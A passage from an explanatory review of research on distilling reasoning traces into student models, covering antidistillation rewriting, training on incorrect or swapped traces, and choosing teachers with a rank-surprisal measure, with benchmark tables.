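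The PART method, introduced in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025), makes two such changes. It rewrites self-talk such as "Hmm, let's see" as plain statements, then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of its derivation, as in "The answer is 2 × 3 + 7, because 2 × 3 = 6 and 6 + 7 = 13." A reader can follow this easily, but a student trained on it has to predict the answer before writing the steps that lead there. At test time, it may therefore guess first and then try to justify the guess.

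The team trained students on original and rewritten traces and averaged their scores on MATH500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. The last row uses a collection of 114,000 traces, and the others use 17,000.

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 42.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.0 | 35.8 | 10.2 |
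| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.8 | 49.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8 | 63.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, larger collection | 56.1 | 43.6 | 12.5 |

The losses are consistent, but students still learned a lot from the rewritten traces. Ding and colleagues give no scores for untrained students, so we can only roughly estimate the share of the gain kept. Their 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.2% on AIME 2024 with original traces and 46.9% with rewritten ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, the untrained instruction model of the same size scored 16.7%. If Ding and colleagues' student started near that level, it kept about 80% of the gain when trained on rewritten traces.

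The evidence that the traces remain readable comes from 31 people, who made 124 comparisons in total. Most of them found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. The questionnaire didn't test whether participants could follow the reasoning or find mistakes in it.

Ding and colleagues argue that self-talk matters because words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" stay hard for students to predict throughout training, and so keep producing large updates. Li, Xi and colleagues likewise found that the least predictable tokens were mostly words that begin a new step, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Check".

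Large updates help explain why students copy a teacher's style so readily, but they don't show that the words teach reasoning. Removing the keywords lowered the score of Li and colleagues' student by only about three points. Without "Wait", the student still has to predict the start of a new approach, so the training signal may move to the words that begin it. The order of the steps therefore more likely caused most of the damage in PART, though its rewriting of self-talk went further than deleting keywords. But in Du and colleagues' experiment, putting human solutions in the order of discovery did not make them teach better, so good order is not always enough.

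A developer who knows about such a defence may be able to recover much of what it removes. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested two other defences that both change the teacher's choice of tokens as it writes. Antidistillation sampling avoids tokens that would help a student learn, and Product-of-Experts mixes the teacher's predictions with those of a weaker model. The team trained ordinary students on the resulting traces, as well as adaptive students that gave more weight to the traces most likely to reduce their errors on a separate set of problems.

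On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student scored about 57% with undefended traces. Antidistillation sampling reduced this to 34% for the ordinary student but only to 52% for the adaptive one. With Product-of-Experts, the ordinary student scored 39% and the adaptive one 49%. Some of the traces that received little weight were plainly broken, including one that kept repeating the word "raiding".

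Allouah and colleagues did not test PART, and choosing among traces may work less well against it because it changes every trace in the same way. But PART keeps nearly all of the original content, so a developer could probably have another model move the conclusions back to their original places. Ding and colleagues use separate prompts to remove self-talk and to put conclusions first, so it would be easy to train a separate student on traces with only one of these changes and measure how much each contributes.

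## Does a trace have to be correct?

A wrong final answer does little harm if the reasoning before it is mostly sound. Pretrained students fine-tuned only on such traces have improved almost as much in mathematics as students fine-tuned on correct ones. The gap is far larger when the reasoning is wrong throughout, or when the task is a puzzle that needs an exact result. Small models trained from scratch have learned to solve mazes from traces that belonged to other mazes, but swapping traces in this way failed on arithmetic problems with many steps.

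### Three kinds of error

Here are three faulty traces for the "make 13" puzzle, where the solver has to combine 2, 3 and 7:

| Fault | Trace |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | Multiply the bigger numbers: 3 × 7 = 21, and 21 − 2 = 19. So the answer is 3 × 7 − 2. |
| Wrong steps, right answer | Multiply the smaller two: 2 × 3 = 5, and 5 + 7 = 13. So the answer is 2 × 3 + 7. |
| Trace from another problem | Multiply the bigger numbers: 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 1 = 25. So the answer is 2 × 3 + 7. |

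Rejection sampling removes only traces with wrong final answers. Teachers seldom write a trace for the wrong problem, but researchers can create such data by swapping traces between problems while keeping each problem's correct answer.

Filtering traces by their final answers can keep a trace with worse reasoning and discard one with better reasoning. Chandra and colleagues give an example in which the problem is to count the possible four-course programs chosen from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, where each program must include English and at least one mathematics course. In one trace, the teacher counts the programs with both mathematics courses three times, and 3 + 3 + 3 happens to give the right answer, 9. In another, it divides the programs into the right three groups but miscounts two of them and gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 instead of 9.

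### Students trained only on wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a correct final answer matters. They drew 3,000 mathematics problems at random from a public collection, and Qwen3-4B wrote 16 traces for each with its long reasoning mode off. A program sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with a correct final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. The team trained a separate copy of each student on each set, making three passes over the data.

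The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, including AIME 2024 and MATH, with 16 tries per problem.

| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

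These students trained with the usual SFT loss, and the team repeated the experiment with a second loss. Across both losses, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces and kept 94.7% of the gain. With the usual loss, the two groups' average scores on tests of general knowledge, science and programming were within 1.6 points of each other.

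The result also held with a different teacher, Gemma-3-12B. The gap grew slightly when Qwen3-4B generated the traces with its reasoning mode on, at an average of about 9,000 tokens each. In that setup, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5% when trained on correct traces and 44.4% when trained on incorrect ones.

Much of the gain came from solving familiar kinds of problems more reliably. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 6.9% right on a single try but solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. Training raised these scores to 26.5% and 57.5% with correct traces, and to 25.9% and 56.1% with incorrect ones. Because the student could already solve many of the problems some of the time, it may not have needed correct answers in its training data.

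### Behaviour or facts?

Yu and colleagues propose that students mainly learn behaviour from traces, such as how to divide a problem into parts and carry a derivation through to the end, and that facts and exact calculations matter less. In one of their examples, the problem is to multiply 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The correct trace simplifies the fractions to 2/1, 3/2, …, 502/501, cancels nearly everything and gets 502. The incorrect trace uses the same method but starts at 3/2 and ends at 503/502, so it gets 503/2.

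Three further experiments support the proposal:

- **Testing on the training problems:** Qwen3-4B-Base had seen only wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on them rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%. Training on correct traces raised it by 23.3 points. The student evidently did not memorise the wrong answers, though a problem could come with up to 16 different ones, which would make memorising harder.
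- **Training on problems already solved:** The team selected problems that a student had answered correctly in at least seven of eight tries. This left 444 for an 8-billion-parameter student and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. With enough traces per problem to match the size of the original data, both students gained about as much as they did from 3,000 random problems.
- **Training on fewer problems:** With about the same total number of traces, 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked as well as 16,000 problems with four attempts each.

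The usual loss for a token of probability p is −log p. The second loss, −p, has a gradient p times as large, so improbable tokens have less effect on training. On short worked solutions, switching to −p raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 19.9% to 33.9%. On traces of about 9,000 tokens, it lowered the average from 46.4% to 17.0% and doubled the length of the student's output. Yu and colleagues think the improbable tokens in long traces include the changes of approach and the decision to stop, which the student has to learn.

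They also tested whether incorrect traces help when correct ones are scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces and 26.4% after the team added 2,560 incorrect ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. But the larger set had six times as many traces and, because both runs made 15 passes, six times as many updates. The experiment therefore shows that adding incorrect traces is better than adding none, but not that they are as good as extra correct ones.

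### Is the comparison fair?

Sorting traces by whether their answers are correct puts more hard problems in the incorrect set. That set is also 16% larger, so training on it took about 600 updates instead of 520. Both differences could hide some of the harm from the errors, and Yu and colleagues don't describe any attempt to match the sets.

These differences probably do not explain the whole result, since the same team found that training on easy problems or on a small set of problems worked almost as well as training on a broad sample. But a cleaner test would be easy to run with the existing traces. It would use only problems that have both correct and incorrect traces, and take the same number of each from every problem.

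The larger limitation, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that many of the incorrect traces are nearly correct. A competent teacher wrote them, and a program sorted them only by final answer. Chandra and colleagues checked a small number of traces by hand and found the same pattern. Six of ten wrong-answer traces by Gemma-2-27B-IT and seven of ten by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had only minor problems. Among ten right-answer traces from each teacher, four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's had faulty reasoning. Sorting by final answer thus leaves good and bad reasoning in both sets, so we should expect only a small difference between students trained on them.

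### When the errors go deeper

Chandra and colleagues also asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to write completely flawed reasoning traces for problems from MATH, and kept the traces that reached wrong answers. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The answer is 3, but the flawed trace multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and gets 9.26.

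The team mixed these with right-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result:

| Share of completely flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH500 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

Without any training, the student scored 12%, or 17% with four worked examples in the prompt. After training only on flawed traces, it scored below 12%. The student found the flawed traces about as easy to predict as the right-answer ones, with average losses of 0.59 and 0.57 at the start of training, but their familiar wording did not make up for the bad reasoning.

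Ordinary wrong-answer traces did much less harm, except on one task. Each cell in the next table gives the student's best accuracy after training on wrong-answer traces, followed by its best accuracy after training on right-answer traces from the same teacher. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 19 / 23 | 23 / 22 | 53 / 52 |
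| GSM8K | 40 / 38 | 59 / 58 | 69 / 70 |
| MBPP | 26 / 29 | 43 / 49 | 45 / 47 |
| Countdown | 16 / 36 | 21 / 38 | 18 / 34 |

On Countdown, right-answer traces gave about twice the accuracy of wrong-answer traces. With four examples in the prompt, the untrained students scored 6%, 16% and 9%, so wrong-answer traces produced only 23% to 36% of the gain over that baseline that right-answer traces did. A Countdown trace can get every calculation right and still miss the target, and the student's whole task is to find the combination that reaches it. A student trained only on wrong-answer traces sees only answers that the teacher should have rejected. But in a mathematics problem, one slip can make the final answer wrong even though the rest of the solution is useful.

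Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, compared how several kinds of damage to traces affected one student model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes on ten examples and averaged the model's scores on five mathematics tests.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | – |
| Correct | 64.0 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 62.6 | 94% |
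| Disrupted steps | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% |
| Steps that do not match the solution | 46.7 | 34% |
| Final answers only | 8.3 | none |

Ten examples cannot teach much mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the student mostly learned a format. However, the steps also had to belong together. The mismatched examples in the table had well-formed steps, yet they kept only about a third of the gain and lowered the score on MATH500 from 54.2% to 48.4%. The ranking agrees with the experiments by Li and colleagues, where wrong answers reduced the student's gain by about a quarter and shuffled steps removed most of it.

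### Traces from another maze

Experiments on solver-generated traces have led to a stronger claim, that a trace need not relate to its problem at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30-cell mazes. Some models learned from A* logs for the maze in the question. Others learned from swapped logs, each recording the search of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the maze in the question.

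The team then repeated the experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using logs written in sentences and 50,000 mazes instead of 500,000. The training mazes had no loops. The table gives the percentage of test mazes in which each model found a legal path to the goal.

| Model and training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
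| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Pretrained, paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Pretrained, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Pretrained, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The models trained from scratch did as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and far better than with no traces. When the training mazes had randomly placed walls, swapped traces did clearly better than correct ones, scoring 89.1% against 56.2% on new mazes of that type. Swapped traces still led, 86.8% to 64.9%, when the team retrained both models from a different random start.

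In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This may be because a model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but not traces that are relevant half the time.

They describe the pretrained results as largely consistent with the others, because even with swapped traces the model scored far above its untrained 1.3%. The paths-only row suggests a different reading, because training on paths alone took the pretrained model to 99.7%. The swapped traces therefore added nothing, and in the open caves the model scored much lower with them. The pretrained student benefited only from traces that belonged to the maze, which raised its accuracy on mazes with long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%.

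### Wrong reasoning before a right answer

The same research group tested incorrect traces in question answering in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). Each question came with a passage of text, and a rule-based program wrote a two-part trace giving the type of question and the facts needed to answer it. For the incorrect version, the program gave a wrong type and irrelevant facts but kept the right answer.

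One question asks where a man worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. After training on incorrect traces, one student model cited a Lisbon university job that had ended in 1960.

The three datasets are CoTemp QA, with questions about overlapping periods, MARCO, with real search queries, and bAbI, with simple reasoning exercises.

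| Dataset and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

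Students trained on incorrect traces beat those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, once by only three questions. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably improve answers, and the table supports this. It is weaker evidence on whether a useful trace has to be correct, because in five comparisons students trained on answers alone did better than those trained on correct traces. These questions often need only one fact from the passage, which a student can find without writing anything first. On MARCO, the one dataset where correct traces never did worse than answers alone, they beat incorrect traces by about 5 or 6 points.

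### Arithmetic that needs many steps

A stricter test needs problems that a model cannot solve without its trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school word problems. Each problem lists relations between quantities, such as "the number of each Salt Marsh's Manatee equals 3 more than each Manatee's Ileum", and the model must find one of the quantities. A correct trace calculates each quantity after the ones it depends on. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

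The team trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. It trained some models on swapped traces. For others, it took a certain share of each trace's sentences, starting from the beginning, and shuffled all their tokens together. Both kinds of trace kept the correct final answer.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 | Exactly 23 |
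|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the model trained on swapped traces learned essentially nothing from them about the longer problems. On shorter problems it scored 81.7%, below the 87.6% of the model trained without traces. The 81.7% is an average over problems of different lengths. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven.

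Training on lightly shuffled traces did no measurable harm, although every trace the model then wrote failed the validity check. Its small lead over training on clean traces could be chance, since two clean runs differed by about ten points at 23 operations. The shuffled block still contains the names and values from the first steps, and the remaining steps are intact. A checker can therefore reject a trace that still holds most of the information needed for the answer.

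Even the model trained on clean traces wrote more invalid ones as the problems got longer. The share of its correct answers that followed an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) with 23. About half of those 750 traces had no visible mistake in form or arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem.

The design of iGSM makes such lucky answers more likely than in ordinary mathematics. With only 23 possible values, two quantities often have the same value. In 234 of the 750 cases, the model used or combined the wrong quantities without changing the value. In another 119, it later multiplied its wrong value by zero. So the trend with length is more informative than the exact percentages.

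### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of error. If a good solution has a slip near the end, the student still has hundreds of sound steps to imitate, and the SFT loss is spread over all of them. Slips also vary from trace to trace, so training reinforces the sound steps, which recur, more than any single mistake. Traces with invented formulas and steps that don't fit together contain little worth imitating.

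Pretraining affects how much the student has to learn from the traces. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already learned a lot of mathematics and needed only ten examples to start using it well, so wrong answers hardly mattered. When the untrained student had almost no success, as on Countdown, correct traces were far better. Models trained from scratch have to learn everything from the data, including what a maze is. They can learn how cells connect even from a swapped log, and its length may give them room for calculations that do not appear in the text. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens also helped on some tasks.

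The third factor is how far the test goes beyond the training data. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes had different layouts but the same grid size, while the longer arithmetic problems required more sequential steps. A model can do only a limited amount of sequential calculation before it has to write something down, and from then on it needs a relevant trace. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model trained on correct traces on longer mazes, and its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%. They report no such test for swapped traces, which would show whether the two studies really disagree.

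### When to filter by answer

Checking an answer is easy if a reference answer exists, but filtering can discard many traces, 54% of the pool in Yu and colleagues' experiment. They compared training on the correct traces with training on the incorrect ones, whereas a developer has to choose between the correct traces and the whole pool. Filtering is safer for a developer who has plenty of correct traces, because adding incorrect ones helps little and Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.5 points when trained on incorrect traces alone.

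Filtering out traces with wrong answers is clearly worthwhile on puzzles, and probably on other tasks where an answer is useless unless it meets an exact condition. Chandra and colleagues' student models did about twice as well on Countdown when trained on traces with right answers. On short programming tasks the advantage was 2 to 6 points, which still justifies running a few tests on each program.

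If the teacher solves only a few of the problems, a strict filter can leave too little data. Developers should first sample more attempts, then consider keeping some incorrect traces and comparing the resulting student with one trained only on correct traces. Keeping incorrect traces is reasonable only if the teacher is competent. Reading about 20 of its failures would show whether they are mostly small mistakes or mostly nonsense, and Chandra and colleagues' results suggest that even 25% nonsense harms the student.

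When problems have no reference answers, paying experts to write them just to filter traces makes little sense. The money would be better spent on finding traces that contradict themselves or stray from the problem, since those faults do more damage than a wrong final answer.

A correct answer also becomes weaker evidence of valid reasoning as problems get harder for the teacher. If Puduppully and colleagues' clean model were the teacher on problems with 23 operations, 42% of its traces would be valid without filtering. Keeping only traces with correct answers would raise this to 68%. Almost a third of the training data would still contain invalid reasoning, so a developer who needs valid steps has to check the steps directly.

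## Why does a stronger teacher not always produce a better student?

Benchmarks score a teacher's answers, but a student learns from the reasoning that leads to them. In the largest comparison so far, a teacher's size and accuracy were both weak predictors of how well its students did in mathematics. Some teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters produced better students than others with hundreds of billions, and the three worst teachers wrote short, clipped traces. A simple measure based on the student's predictions reproduces much of this ranking. The reason it works is less clear, and other experiments have ranked some of the same teachers differently.

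### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired each of eleven teachers with each of five base models. Every teacher wrote three traces for each of the same 5,000 mathematics problems, giving three sets of 5,000 traces. For each pairing, the team trained a separate student on each set for eight to ten passes and averaged the three results. They did not filter out traces with wrong answers, and 78% to 86% of each teacher's answers were correct.

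The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500, with four attempts per problem and an output limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Tokens per trace | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 12,078 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.2 | 12,571 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
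| gpt-oss-120B | 88.3 | 2,552 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 8,798 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,070 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 92.3 | 10,887 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 10,993 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.4 | 3,823 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
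| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 3,643 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 10,474 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.3 | 13,146 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as good as the best teacher for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the other three students scored 4.6 to 6.1 points lower with it than with their best teacher. Yang and colleagues conclude that the value of a set of traces depends heavily on the student.

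Their results also support a simpler interpretation, that a few teachers suit almost every student. The five students' scores average 50.7 when each student has its best teacher and 50.4 when they all have Qwen3-4B. A shared model family doesn't explain this, because the Llama student also did best with Qwen3-4B.

The three teachers with traces under 4,000 tokens were the worst for every student except Qwen3-14B. The comparison fixed the number of traces but not the number of tokens, so one pass through the traces covered about 13 million tokens from gpt-oss-120B and 60 million from DeepSeek-R1. But length is only part of the explanation. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-4B both wrote very long traces, and students learned much more from Qwen3-4B's.

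### Other comparisons of teachers

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, compared three teachers on a much larger scale. Each teacher answered the same 1.89 million questions, covering mathematics, programming, science and general conversation. The team filtered the answers with automatic checks, then trained Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's set for two passes.

| Teacher | Tokens per answer | Perplexity | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
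|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 (32B) | 3,757 | 2.5 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4,197 | 3.0 | 79.4 | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,785 | 2.9 | 70.9 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 |

Students trained on the smallest teacher's traces scored highest on every test, although that teacher was not the strongest. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) reports that it outperforms DeepSeek-R1 and comes close to Qwen3-235B on reasoning tasks. Length can't explain why its students beat DeepSeek-R1's, because the two teachers' answers averaged almost the same number of tokens.

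AM-Thinking-v1 may have been the best teacher because its text was already familiar to the student. Both started from the same base model, and a 32-billion-parameter model could predict AM-Thinking-v1's text more easily than the other teachers' text. The team that ran the comparison had also developed AM-Thinking-v1, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison with a student from another model family.

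The other two teachers do not rank consistently. Qwen3-235B beat DeepSeek-R1 on three of these four tests, but DeepSeek-R1 was the better teacher for all five students in the 55 pairings. Yang and colleagues used later versions of both models, so a ranking may not hold even for the next release.

Two other projects support the use of smaller teachers. *ScaleDiff* (2025) found that Qwen3-235B was only slightly better than Qwen3-8B as a teacher on difficult mathematics problems, and used Qwen3-8B because it was cheaper. OpenThoughts also found that stronger models are not necessarily better teachers, and generated the traces in its OpenThoughts3 collection with QwQ-32B rather than the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

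A different experiment changes a teacher's style while keeping most of its knowledge the same. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, blended QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the same family that writes short traces. They took a weighted average of the two models' parameters:

θ(blend) = λ θ(short) + (1 − λ) θ(long)

Raising λ from 0 to 1 gradually shortened the traces. Two 3-billion-parameter students typically did better with a blended teacher than with either original model. This fits the earlier evidence that small students struggle with long traces, though blending also changes how often the teacher is right.

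### Why surprisal is not enough

One obvious way to choose traces is to take those with the lowest average surprisal under the student, because they are closest to what it would write anyway. High surprisal did go with poor results when students copied polished human solutions. Across model teachers, however, the pattern is not so simple. Here are seven of the teachers with Qwen2.5-7B as the student, in order of surprisal:

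| Teacher | Average surprisal | Average rank | Ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 1.84 | 3.09 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.24 | 4.56 | 3.69 | 40.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

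Surprisal alone isn't a reliable way to choose a teacher. Magistral-Small had the lowest surprisal but was a poor teacher, probably because its traces repeat too much of what the student already does. gpt-oss-20B had the highest and was even worse. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were in the middle with almost the same surprisal, yet their students finished 4.7 points apart.

Rank shows how a token compares with the student's other options, which surprisal does not. A token's rank is its position when we sort all possible next tokens by the student's probabilities, so the most probable token has rank 1. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6 whether it is the student's fifth choice or its sixtieth, but as the fifth choice it is much closer to something the student might write.

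### The Rank-Surprisal Ratio

Yang and colleagues propose that a good trace contains tokens that are improbable but still rank near the top. They measure this with the Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR), where lower is better:

RSR = Σₖ min(rₖ, 100) / Σₖ sₖ

Here rₖ is the rank of the k-th token in the trace and sₖ is its surprisal. The cap treats every token beyond the student's hundredth choice as equally unfamiliar. Three invented traces of three tokens each show how the ratio behaves:

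| Trace | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of capped ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| Unexpected but plausible | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 4.42 | 1.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.6, 0.003, 0.0005 | 1, 40, 200 | 141 | 13.92 | 10.1 |

The first trace has ideal ranks but little surprisal, so the student can learn little from it. The third has the most surprisal, but its ranks grow much faster. Without the cap, its ratio would be 17.3.

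Real traces differ in similar ways. In one passage, gpt-oss-20B writes "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?" The student, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked "Check" as the 153rd most probable next token, "no" as the 504th and "trick" as the 1,414th. A passage by Nemotron-Super begins "But the problem doesn't mention the height of", and nearly every token in it was the student's most probable next token.

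The formula divides one sum by another because averaging the ratios of individual tokens doesn't work. When the student is almost certain of a token, the surprisal is close to zero and the ratio becomes enormous. For Qwen2.5-7B, these averages ran into the millions. The team therefore weighted each token's ratio by its surprisal, which cancels the surprisal in the numerator:

Σₖ sₖ (rₖ / sₖ) / Σₖ sₖ = Σₖ rₖ / Σₖ sₖ

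### How well the ratio predicts a student's score

For each student, the team compared the ranking of the eleven teachers by RSR with their ranking by the student's final score. The Spearman correlation, which has an absolute value of 1 when two rankings match perfectly, averaged 0.86 across the five students. It was 0.59 for average rank, 0.53 for trace length and 0.49 for average surprisal, but only 0.23 for the teacher's own score and 0.01 for the teacher's size.

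The three teachers with short traces account for some of RSR's success, because they have high ratios and their students perform poorly. If we recalculate from the published figures without them, the average correlation falls to about 0.7, which is still useful. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation among the remaining eight teachers is at least 0.8 with RSR and close to zero with surprisal.

RSR also depends less on the individual student than its purpose suggests. Calculating it with Qwen3-14B for every student lowered the correlation only to 0.79. Much of what RSR measures must therefore be a general property of the traces, which fits the finding that a few teachers suit almost every student. A crude score based on trace length and the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" reached a correlation of 0.65 without using the student.

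The choice of cap matters more. The correlation is 0.82 with a cap of 500 but only 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. A cap that works for these eleven teachers may not be the best for others.

### Using the ratio to choose traces

The team next used RSR to choose one trace per problem from the 33 available. The table compares the results with those from other selection methods.

| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
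|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Lowest surprisal | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Best according to a language model | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest RSR | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| Best single teacher | 77.4 | 28.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 34.2 |
| One trace per problem from every teacher | 72.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 |

RSR gave better results than the other selection methods for every student, but it did little better than the best single teacher. Between 45% and 77% of the traces it selected came from QwQ-32B. In a smaller test with seven teachers and no QwQ-32B, Qwen3-14B scored 76.8 when trained on the selected traces and 77.2 when trained on traces from its best single teacher. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.0 on the selected traces and 52.0 on those from its best single teacher.

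The main advantage of RSR is therefore that it takes little compute. Calculating it for 5,000 traces takes about one GPU-hour, whereas training a 7-billion-parameter student on them takes about 56. For Llama-3.1-8B, the amount of data mattered more than the selection, since the model scored 13 points higher when trained on 55,000 unselected traces than on the 5,000 selected ones.

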